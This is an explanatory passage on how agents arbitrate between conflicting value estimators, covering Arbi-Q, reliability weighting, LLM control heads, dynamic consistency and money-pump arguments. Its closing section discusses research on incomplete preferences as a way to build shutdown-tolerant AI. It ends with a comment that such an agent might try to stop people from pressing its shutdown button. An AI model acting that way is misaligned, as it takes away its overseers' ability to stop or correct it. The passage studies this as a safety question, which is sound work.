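With these rewards, Arbi-Q and an agent that added up values learned by Sarsa scored about the same. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf estimator's rewards by ten, the score of the agent that added values fell, while Arbi-Q's did not. Arbi-Q also did equally well whether the estimators used Sarsa or Q-learning, a choice that matters a great deal when an agent adds their values.

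The result is less impressive than it looks. Arbi-Q uses only each estimator's preferred action, which rescaling doesn't affect, so its score was almost certain to stay the same. Arbi-Q also had an advantage over an agent that learned only from the separate rewards, because its arbiter's reward was the score used in the evaluation. Even so, it did no better than adding the estimators' values when the scales matched.

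Like W-learning, Arbi-Q can't choose a compromise that no estimator ranks first. It also saves less memory than separate estimators usually do. Each estimator needs only the positions of the rabbit and one other object, which gives 625 states, but an arbiter that observes everything has 15,625. Its table is half the size of a single learner's because it chooses between two estimators instead of four moves. The saving disappears once there are as many estimators as actions.

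### Trusting the more reliable estimator

An arbiter can also choose between estimators based on their records of accuracy, an idea that comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain resolves conflicts between habit and planning by relying on whichever is less uncertain. In 2014, Sang Wan Lee and colleagues developed a version that estimates reliability from prediction errors.

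Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, built this into four simulated agents searching a building for a radio beacon. Each agent has a habit estimator, which learns from rewards as they arrive, and a planning estimator, which learns by replaying remembered moves. The agent combines their values with a weight w:

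Q = (1 − w) × Q(habit) + w × Q(planning)

w = reliability of planning / (reliability of planning + reliability of habit)

To measure reliability, the agent counts how many of an estimator's N prediction errors were close to zero. If that number is n, then

reliability = n(N + 1) / (N − n)

Suppose 80 of the planner's last 100 errors were close to zero, compared with 50 of the habit estimator's last 100. Their reliabilities are then 404 and 101, so the planner gets 80 per cent of the weight.

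The agents also had a bias towards doorways and away from areas without satellite positioning. Over 40 simulations, the full method settled on good routes fastest, after about 200 episodes. The biases helped the agents avoid areas where the habit estimator's predictions were poor, so they relied less on planning than agents without the biases. But the comparison did not include a version with a fixed weight, so it doesn't show how much the changing weight contributed.

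The measure of reliability also depends on the scale of the rewards. The planner's error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, while the habit estimator's error is in units of reward. Both errors count as close to zero below the same threshold, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the habit estimator look less reliable. In addition, a planner can predict every position correctly and still have poor values.

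Weighting by reliability makes sense here because both estimators predict the same reward. It could be dangerous if the estimators served separate goals. Battery use is easier to predict than pedestrians' movements, so a delivery robot that weighted by reliability would give more weight to saving battery than to avoiding pedestrians.

### Learning how much each goal matters now

For separate goals, the weights should depend on what is at stake in the current state. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall. Its two estimators rate the three possible moves from 0 to 1:

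| | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cleaning | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.9 |

The robot drives into the wall if the estimates are simply added, but turns right if avoiding collisions is given more weight. The example makes addition look slightly worse than it is, since an accurate estimator would be unlikely to rate driving into the wall at 0.6.

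Tajmajer's agent learns these weights, called decision values. Each estimator has an extra output that predicts the discounted sum of its future rewards, with penalties counted as positive. A goal therefore gets more weight as the agent approaches a reward or penalty for that goal. The agent rescales each output by its mean and spread to keep the weights between 0 and 1.

Tajmajer trained simulated vacuum cleaners with equal priorities for avoiding collisions, cleaning and recharging, then tested them with nine other sets of priorities. At equal priorities, the version with decision values had a total reward of −75.9, compared with −38.5 for plain addition. With the other priorities, its total reward was higher than plain addition's in only four of nine cases, including all three in which cleaning had the highest priority. But when each version was compared with its own score at equal priorities,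 the one with decision values did better in seven of the nine.

This may be because decision values measure how close a reward is, not how much the choice of action affects it. A robot that will reach its charger whatever it does would still give recharging a high weight, whereas the loss in W-learning would be close to zero.

### Control heads in language-model agents

Similar arbiters now decide which language model should handle a task. Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Latent Control*, add two small networks, called control heads, to a language model that they otherwise leave unchanged. Both heads read the model's internal activations as it writes an answer:

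- The capability head predicts how adequate the answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.8, a larger model takes over.
- If the smaller model keeps the task, the resolution head scores three alternatives to answering directly, namely asking for more information, using a tool and declining. The agent takes the highest-scoring alternative if its score is above 0.5, and otherwise answers.

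Another language model graded answers against reference answers, and these grades were used to train the capability head. The table shows scores for the smaller model, the larger model and the combination. The savings are relative to always using the larger model and assume that the smaller one is free to run.

| Test and models | Smaller | Larger | Combined | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating phone apps, Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 90.7% |
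| Operating phone apps, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 85.8% |
| Six other benchmarks, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 53.0% |
| Six other benchmarks, Qwen3-VL 2B and 32B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 27.2% |

In the first test, the agent called the larger model only 300 times, compared with 3,595 when that model did everything.

The capability head worked better than the model's own judgement, as a separate judge had for Quan and colleagues' policies. When prompted to hand over tasks it was unsure about, the smaller model rarely did so. The probabilities it gave to its own words were also poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

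The resolution head raised one small model's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% and another's from 57.9% to 69.5% on questions that call for one of the four responses. Its training examples came from the same benchmark as these questions, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

The researchers also used the capability head to decide when a model should search the web for the answer to a trivia question. One model's score rose from 0.292 to 0.756, while its searches increased from 67 to 518. The paper also reports that the number of necessary searches the model missed fell by 65.5%, from 708 to 244. But for every model tested, this number equals the number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so it isn't separate evidence. Much of the improvement may come from searching more often.

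The best threshold depends on the models and the task. If the head's score p were the smaller model's true chance of success, it would be worth handing over when

p < larger model's chance of success − cost of using it / value of a correct answer

If the larger model succeeds 90% of the time and costs a tenth of what a correct answer is worth, the threshold should be 0.8. If it succeeds only 60% of the time at the same cost, the threshold should be 0.5. The head estimates only the smaller model's chance of success, so a fixed threshold of 0.8 can send tasks to the larger model even when it is no more likely than the smaller one to complete them.

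### Does a learned arbiter only move the problem?

A critic could object that a learned arbiter replaces one difficult choice with another. Designers no longer have to put the estimators on a common scale, but someone has to write the arbiter's reward, and Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do so. In their experiment, finding food earns 0.5 more than an uneventful step and being eaten by the wolf earns 0.5 less, which implicitly sets a one-to-one exchange rate between the two events.

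Mistakes in this reward can also affect much of the agent's behavior. If an uneventful step earned 1, the same as a meal, selecting the food estimator would never earn the arbiter any extra reward. The rabbit would stop looking for food even if that estimator's values were perfect. And if the arbiter learns while the estimators are still learning, an estimator that it seldom selects gets little experience of the actions it rates highest. Its values may then stay poor, which makes the arbiter even less likely to select it.

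In Quan and colleagues' experiments, the arbiter's success depended heavily on its shared value function. They chose between two kinds for each type of task. Using the other kind lowered average success by about 20 points, more than cancelling the arbiter's 14-point gain over the best single policy. Replacing the learned model of the environment with a perfect simulator raised success by only 2 points. With three cubes, the other kind of value function would have done better, raising the arbiter's success rate from 1% to 9%, compared with 5% for the best single policy.

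One reply is that a single arbiter is easier to specify and check than many scales. The designers describe once what the whole agent should achieve, and they don't have to rescale the other parts when they change one. They can also record which estimator was in control at each step and notice, for example, that the food estimator took control while the wolf was nearby.

Developers can also test a single judge directly. Quan and colleagues took pairs of recorded states from which an agent had reached the same goal, and checked how often each value function gave the higher value to the state from which the agent got there sooner. On all four datasets they examined, including the one with three cubes, the value function that did better on this test also worked better in practice. They ran the test only after the main experiments, but a developer could run it before deployment.

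If designers can write a good reward for the whole agent, they could train a single agent on it instead of training an arbiter, or divide it among estimators that share one policy and add up their values. A learned arbiter is therefore most useful when retraining isn't practical, as with finished policies, large language models and components written by other people. It helps least when people disagree about how much each goal is worth, because they have to settle that disagreement to write the arbiter's reward.

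How much harm an arbiter's mistake can do depends on the estimators it chooses from. If every estimator's top-ranked action is acceptable, a wrong choice wastes time or money. In the phone tests, it meant an unnecessary call to a larger model or a failed task. But the delivery robot's speed estimator ranks A highest, even though A scores 0 for keeping clear of pedestrians, and the robot will take A if the arbiter wrongly picks that estimator even once.

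## Whether the combined agent sticks to its plans

An arbitration rule can look reasonable at every decision and still make an agent abandon its plans. Most agents choose afresh at each step, so the plan that looks best today works only if the agent still prefers to follow it tomorrow. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preference today about tomorrow's action matches its preference tomorrow. An agent can respond to new information and still be consistent, because a full plan specifies what to do for each thing the agent might learn. It is inconsistent if it foresaw a situation, decided what to do in it, and then does something else.

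### Four axioms and a weighted sum

The usual standard for a consistent decision-maker is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in 1944. It deals with prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
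- Transitivity: if X equals or beats Y, and Y equals or beats Z, then X also equals or beats Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the prospect with the highest average utility. Slack violates transitivity, and strict priority violates continuity because an agent that puts safety first refuses any gamble with even a tiny chance of lower safety, however much speed it might gain.

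In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied what follows if the members of a group and the group as a whole all obey these axioms. The mathematics applies equally to an agent and its estimators. Harsanyi added one condition, that the whole is indifferent between two prospects whenever every part is. Apart from a constant, it then follows that

value to the whole = w₁ × value to part 1 + w₂ × value to part 2 + …

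with the same weights for every prospect. If the whole must also favour any prospect that some part prefers and no part opposes, the weights are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's explanation of the proof relies on comparing two coin flips. Suppose two estimators score outcomes from 0 to 10. One flip leads to (10, 10) or (0, 0), and the other to (10, 0) or (0, 10). Under either flip, each estimator has an even chance of 10 and of 0, so both estimators are indifferent and the whole must be too. The whole also averages its utilities U, so

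U(10, 10) + U(0, 0) = U(10, 0) + U(0, 10)

If we set U(0, 0) to zero, the value of satisfying both estimators is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone. Repeating the argument with other scores gives the weighted sum. The minimum fails the test because it gives 10 on the left and 0 on the right.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so designers still need a common scale. In 1967, Peter Diamond disputed one of its premises, independence. He argued that when only one of two people can receive something, tossing a coin may be better than giving it to either outright, even if both outcomes are equally good. A designer who wants an agent to treat its goals fairly might accept this objection.

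### Planning to work tomorrow

The four axioms concern preferences at a single time. To stick to its plans, an agent must also keep its preferences in line as time passes, which is difficult if its goals have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play earns 0.5 for one objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 for the other, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values:

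| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. For today, the agent compares 0.5 for playing with 0.3 for working. For tomorrow, it compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. But the next day it again compares 0.5 with 0.3, so it plays. It plays every day and collects a total of 1.00, a third of what it would get by always working.

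The agent can fail to stick to its plan even when both objectives evaluate that plan correctly. This differs from attractors, which arise because the estimators make incompatible assumptions about later actions. Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help the agent. If it knows that it will play tomorrow whatever it does now, it still gains 0.2 by playing today.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes similar reversals in people. For example, someone may intend to save for retirement but prefer to spend whenever a chance to save comes up. In Pitis's example, an agent with only one of the objectives would stick to its plans, because each objective's discount rate stays the same from day to day. The reversal arises only when the agent adds the objectives together.

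### Why different discount factors cause the reversal

Pitis proves that the problem is general. The following statements cannot all be true:

- Each objective's preferences obey the expected-utility axioms, are dynamically consistent, and depend only on the current state and what happens from then on.
- The same is true of the agent's overall preferences.
- The agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its objectives are.
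- At least two objectives that carry weight have different discount factors, and their future values can vary separately.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's overall value must be a weighted sum. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of some way of continuing from tomorrow on. Today the agent ranks the possible continuations by

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

If it is in the same state tomorrow and has no memory of today, it ranks them by

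w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

The two rankings agree on every continuation only if γ₁ = γ₂. In the example, the agent today gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, but tomorrow it will weight them equally.

Designers could give every objective the same discount factor. This makes the agent consistent, but may also change its preferences. With a factor of 0.9 for both objectives, the agent in the example would plan to play every day and would do so.

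Pitis instead lets the agent's preferences depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and remembers the result. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so the agent compares 0.25 with 0.27, goes to work as planned and gets the full 3.20. It stores only one extra number for each objective.

A single reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reproduce this behaviour. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reports a broader result by Skalse and Abate, who showed that most tasks with several objectives can't be represented by any such reward.

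The drawback of remembering the weights is that the first day's preferences determine the agent's choices on all later days. After ten days, the weights are about 0.001 for play and 0.35 for work, so the agent would choose a day of play only if it were more than 200 times as rewarding as usual. That may be acceptable if the agent has one owner with a settled purpose. It is harder to justify if the objectives belong to different people, because those who arrive later would be bound by weights chosen before they came.

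Pitis also considers an agent that commits for only N steps at a time. If the agent in the example resets its weights every ten days, it plays one day in ten and gets about 3.04 by the first day's standard. If it resets them daily, it plays forever. The length of the commitment therefore determines how much the agent's later preferences affect its choices.

### A preference that lasts until the coin lands

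The worst-case rule, which maximises the lowest score, can cause a reversal even without discounting. Suppose two estimators score A at (10, 0), B at (0, 10) and C at (4, 4). A coin flip between A and B averages 5 on both estimators, so the agent prefers the flip to C. But once the coin has landed, the agent prefers C to whichever option came up, because A and B each have a lowest score of 0.

Once the coin lands, the agent holds either A or B, and its lowest score is 0. If C is still available, the agent switches to it, even though the coin gave it no information about A, B or C. If flipping lowers each score by 0.5, the agent expected a lowest score of 4.5 but ends up with 3.5 on both estimators. It would have scored 4 on both by choosing C at the start. An agent that weighted the estimators equally would score A, B and a free flip at 5 each, and would not choose C before or after the flip.

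The agent's mistake depends on averaging the scores before taking the minimum. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three ways to apply a scoring rule to several objectives:

- to the average result over many runs
- to the result of each run, before averaging
- to the rewards at each step, before adding them up

For a weighted sum, all three lead to the same best policy. For the minimum, the flip scores 5 if the average result is scored, but 0 if each result is scored separately. An agent that scores each result separately takes C immediately and has no reason to change its mind. But both estimators value the flip at 5 and C at 4, so the agent has chosen the option that both rate lower.

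Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem may call for more than one of these methods. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The next most skilled worker would receive 28 in a day on that task, which is above the daily level. But if that worker did it only twice and spent the other 28 days on a task with a dose of 10, the monthly total would be 336, which is below the monthly level. Checking only daily doses would therefore miss the problem with the first schedule, and checking only monthly totals would miss the problem with the second.

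### Foreseeing the switch or keeping to the plan

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such reversals. A naive agent ignores them, as the agent that paid for the flip did. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and chooses the best option given those predictions. A resolute agent makes a plan and follows it even when it later prefers something else. Hey and Lotito found in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* that most people in their experiment were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated.

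A sophisticated agent with the worst-case rule knows that the flip will leave it with 3.5, so it takes C. This avoids the loss but gives up a plan it values at 4.5. If it could make C unavailable after the flip, it would, because it could then rely on itself to keep A or B, whereas an agent with stable preferences would never give up value to have fewer options.

A sophisticated agent may even refuse free information. Suppose it has a ticket that gives it A on heads and B on tails, and it may exchange the ticket for C. If it doesn't know how the coin landed, it keeps the ticket, whose lowest average is 5. If it looks at the coin first, it exchanges the ticket whatever it sees and gets 4. It would therefore give up as much as one point to avoid looking.

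Economists disagree about how damaging this is. People who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, can behave the same way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating this aversion as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, including avoiding information and letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour comes from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the ticket example, refusing to look makes sense given the agent's later preferences, because the agent knows it would otherwise make the exchange, but this doesn't show that those preferences are reasonable.

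A resolute agent flips the coin and keeps whatever it gets. Over many flips, it averages 4.5 on each estimator after the cost, which is better than C on both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resoluteness as part of being rational. On Gauthier and McClennen's view, rationality means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns overall, even if it sometimes requires an action that doesn't serve them best.

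Critics point to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They receive the money before the time for drinking, so drinking gains them nothing more. Gauthier and McClennen's view implies that someone who did well to adopt the plan should still drink the toxin, which many people find implausible.

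Whether the agent should stick to its plan after the coin flip depends on what the scores represent. If the estimators make predictions about two different goals and the agent faces many such flips, each goal will get about its share, so keeping to the plan is sensible. If the estimators are rival predictions about one decision, and a score of 0 means disaster, the agent should not keep A merely because the coin might have given it B, and it would have done better to take C at the start.

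Resoluteness is easy to program if the agent can work out its whole policy in advance. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) chooses a strategy at the start and applies it at all later decision times. If the objective cannot be broken down into steps, the result is the best strategy for an agent that can bind itself to a plan. But an agent that keeps learning needs to remember which parts of its plan remain binding when it updates the rest.

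### Taking the worst case at every step

Another remedy is to change the worst-case rule. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a theory in which a decision-maker has a set of probability distributions (priors) and judges each prospect by its lowest expected utility across the set. Epstein and Schneider (2003) extended the theory to sequences of decisions in *Recursive multiple-priors*. They proved that such preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

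A rectangular set lets the agent combine one prior's probabilities for the next step with any of the priors' beliefs about what follows each result. For the coin flip, suppose the agent thinks that either estimator 1 or estimator 2 is right. A rectangular set must also allow the correct estimator to depend on how the coin lands:

| Correct estimator after heads (A) | Correct estimator after tails (B) | Average score if the agent keeps A or B |
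|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the bottom two rows lowers the worst case from 5 to 0, so the agent takes C immediately and never reverses its choice. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) also restores consistency with this kind of enlargement. But the agent has no reason to believe the added rows, because a coin flip cannot affect which estimator is right.

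Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this cost in a version of Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn problem. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green, and someone draws one. The agent believes that the chance of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. It can bet on red or green, or on blue or green, and will learn whether the ball is green before the bets pay out. The lowest chances of winning are:

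| Bet | At the start | If the ball isn't green | At the start, with a rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Blue or green | 67% | 33% | 44% |

With the original set, the agent starts by preferring the bet on blue or green. If it then learns that the ball isn't green, it prefers the bet on red or green, and if it learns that the ball is green, both bets win. The agent starts with a preference it will never have reason to hold later. With the rectangular set, it prefers the bet on red or green throughout, but it treats the chance of red as anything from 20 to 56 per cent, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

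Whether the agent faces this problem depends on the order in which it learns things. If it first learned whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular. Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings but natural in others, especially where uncertainty comes one step at a time. An example is a quantity that rises or falls each day, when the agent knows only a range for the chance that it rises.

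### Robust planning and the loss of learning

The same idea appears in robust Markov decision processes, where an agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and plans for the worst ones in a given set. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes the connection to Epstein and Schneider's work. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only rectangular sets allow step-by-step planning in full generality, although some others allow it in special cases. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) reports that without rectangularity, finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even for two sets of transition probabilities.

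Grand-Clément also shows that an agent which assumes a new worst case at every step may gain nothing from experience. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1, the other leads to a state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. Two models differ on which action leads to the reward. If the same model is correct throughout, the agent can choose at random once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected value of 4.29. But if the worst case can switch models at each visit, past results don't help the agent make the next choice, so it can do no better than choose at random every time, which guarantees only 2.37.

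Planning for the worst case over whole policies can miss out on reward, because the rule ignores any gain that doesn't raise the lowest value. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one policy earns 1 under each of two models, while another earns 1 under one model and 2 under the other, yet the rule treats both as optimal. Choosing the policy with the highest sum across models, among those tied for the best worst case, avoids this problem.

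In agents with two critics, the training targets determine how the agent deals with the coin flip. The following values of the flip leave out its cost and any discounting. In each case, the agent takes the lower of the two critics' final values:

| Value that each critic's target uses after the flip | C still available | C no longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Its own highest value | 7 | 5 |
| Its own value for the action the agent will take | 4 | 5 |
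| The lower of both critics' values for that action | 4 | 0 |

The 7 comes from the illusion of control. Critic 1's estimate assumes that the agent will keep A after heads and switch to C after tails, and critic 2's assumes the opposite. The agent would therefore pay up to 3 for a flip that always ends in C. An agent is sophisticated if its critics value the action it will actually take. A sophisticated agent doesn't pay for the flip while C remains available, but it would still accept the flip if C were about to disappear.

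The shared minimum in the bottom row, which TD3 uses, takes the worst case at every step. It also prevents the pointless flip, but it gives the flip a value of 0 when C will no longer be available, so the agent rejects a flip that both critics rate above C.

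## Whether an agent with conflicting estimators can be exploited

An agent that pays 3 for a coin flip and then takes C anyway could have had C for free, and the seller of the flip profits. Decision theorists call this a money pump, which is a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences even though it accepts each one.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the agent know in advance which offers it will face. Rabinowicz similarly describes the exploiter as a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent. Without these conditions, a loss might show only that the agent was badly informed.

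### A pump for majority voting

Suppose an agent decides between any two items by a majority vote of three estimators, which value the items as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Estimator 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Estimator 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

These rankings form the voting cycle described earlier, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each estimator also values a unit of money at 1 point. The agent starts with A, and a trader charges 1 for each exchange:

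| Trade | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Estimator 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | −11 | +4 | +4 | 2 |
| C for B | +4 | +4 | −11 | 2 |
| B for A | +4 | −11 | +4 | 2 |
| All three | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The agent has A again and is 3 poorer. The trader can repeat the round, and could charge anything below 5 per trade. An agent that summed the same values would refuse the first offer, because every item totals 15, so no exchange is worth a fee.

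The trader must control which two items the agent compares, have B and C to hand over, and be able to collect the fee. The trader doesn't need to know the values in advance, since it can offer exchanges in both directions and see which ones the agent accepts. But the estimators' rankings must form a cycle. If three estimators ranked three items at random, they would form a cycle one time in 18. Estimators that learned from the same data usually agree more than random rankings do, so cycles should be rarer among them. An agent with slack can also have cyclic preferences, and the same trader could exploit it.

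This pump works only if the agent judges each offer by itself. If it knows all three offers, it can see that taking B would lead it back to A with less money. It therefore stops at C, having paid 1 for an item that the majority prefers to A. Gustafsson describes another series of offers that works even on an agent that looks ahead:

1. The agent may pay 1 to keep A and end the dealings.
2. If it refuses, it may exchange A for B at no charge.
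3. If it refuses again, it may exchange A for C at no charge.

The agent reasons backwards from the third offer. It would accept C there, so refusing B at the second offer means getting C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and the majority prefers A minus the fee to B, so the agent pays. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. An agent that could commit in advance to refusing them all would avoid the fee, but the majority prefers C to A, so its votes don't favour that plan.

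### A pump for agents that switch heads

An agent with only two estimators can be money-pumped if the context decides which one is in control. Suppose the delivery robot can carry a light battery pack or a large one. Its speed head rates the light pack 2 points above the large one, and its endurance head rates the large pack 2 points above the light one. The speed head controls the robot on jobs labelled urgent, and the endurance head on ordinary jobs. A depot charges 1 point per swap.

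| Label | Swap | Speed head | Endurance head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Large for light | +1 | −3 |
| Ordinary | Light for large | −3 | +1 |
| Both swaps | None overall | −2 | −2 |

The head in control gains a point from each swap, but after two swaps the robot has its original pack and both heads are 2 points worse off. Each head estimates the value of its preferred pack as if the robot would keep it, which is another case of the illusion of control.

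The depot must make each offer while the head that would accept it is in control, so it needs to know which label goes with which head. It must also charge less than 2. If the depot writes the labels, it can alternate them and collect fees as fast as it can change packs, but if customers write them, it has to wait for the label to change. The robot's preferences are consistent under either label alone, so a test that used only urgent jobs wouldn't reveal the problem.

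### Agents that move only when every estimator agrees

Both pumps fail if the agent accepts a trade only when no estimator gives the result a lower value. Estimator 1 would block the exchange of A for C, and the endurance head would block the first swap of packs. No other series of trades could return the agent to its starting point with less money, because every estimator would give that outcome a lower value than the starting point, and the agent never accepts a trade that lowers any estimator's value.

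In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) used this fact to dispute the claim that an unexploitable agent must act as if it maximised one utility function. In his example, two people must agree on any change to their pizza. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They would trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but they wouldn't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse.

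An indifferent agent would switch toppings for any small bonus, such as a better crust, but this pair keeps the topping it has. Its preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of the four axioms of expected utility theory. The pair also ends up with whichever topping it is offered first. A trader can therefore influence the result by choosing the order of the offers, but can't drain the pair's money.

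Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. His main real-world example is a financial market, where each trader accepts only deals that suit them. What the traders collectively buy depends on how wealth is distributed among them, and that distribution can't be inferred from prices.

Unanimity is a poor rule for most agents with conflicting estimators. In the delivery robot's original table, the first two estimators rank the three actions in opposite orders, so the robot would never leave whichever action it started with. The rule also needs a fallback, because a robot at a junction has to turn one way or the other even when its estimators disagree.

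### The case for a contract between the parts

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee miss gains that they could secure with a contract. Their example gives two people, David and John, these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
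| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can end up with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Under the contract, each gives up one of these vetoes.

Suppose David and John start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With the vetoes, David averages 2 and John 1.5. With the contract, David averages 2.5 and John 2.

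The contract needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. If the two have anchovy three-quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If David gives up his veto with probability one-third, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter of cases. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

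Wentworth and Lorell argue that the group can strike such a bargain whenever it prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If there are no three options like this, a single utility function describes the group's preferences. Groups of maximisers thus have an incentive to become a single maximiser. In the pizza example, the contract ranks the pizzas as the sum of the two utilities does, which fits Harsanyi's theorem.

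They also list several weaknesses. The two people plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They need similar beliefs about which offers will come, and the contract has to allow for new information. On the first point, Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer or a training process could do the planning.

That reply is essential for value estimators because they are functions that output numbers and can't negotiate. The vetoes will stay unless a designer or a training process changes the arbitration rule. The argument gives designers a good reason to replace vetoes with a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that an agent will make the change itself.

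### Safety without complete preferences

Elliott Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If incomplete preferences left an agent worse off, training might remove them and the proposal would fail. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Thornley and Petersen, 2023) argues that an agent can protect itself by never taking an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down.

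Suppose two estimators score A at (6, 2) and B at (2, 6), and a fee lowers A to (5, 1). The agent can't compare B with A, with or without the fee. If it picks at random between options it can't compare, it might give a trader A for B, and then B for A minus the fee. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump, because the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't require it. The agent may also decline the second trade, which leaves the trader with A instead of B and no fee.

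Under the proposed rule, an agent that has given up A for B won't then accept A minus the fee. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A minus the fee. To follow the rule, the agent has to remember that it gave up A.

Petersen extends the rule to choices between whole plans. He proves that the agent never follows a plan it considers worse than another available one, provided that its preferences contain no cycles and it knows what offers may come. The proof also covers cases where chance affects the offers. Such an agent would also get the gain from Wentworth and Lorell's contract, because the plan with the contract has a higher average for both people than the plan with the vetoes.

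Wentworth replied in a comment that the agent settles its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. If that plan happens to involve nobody pressing the shutdown button, the agent might then try to stop people from pressing it.

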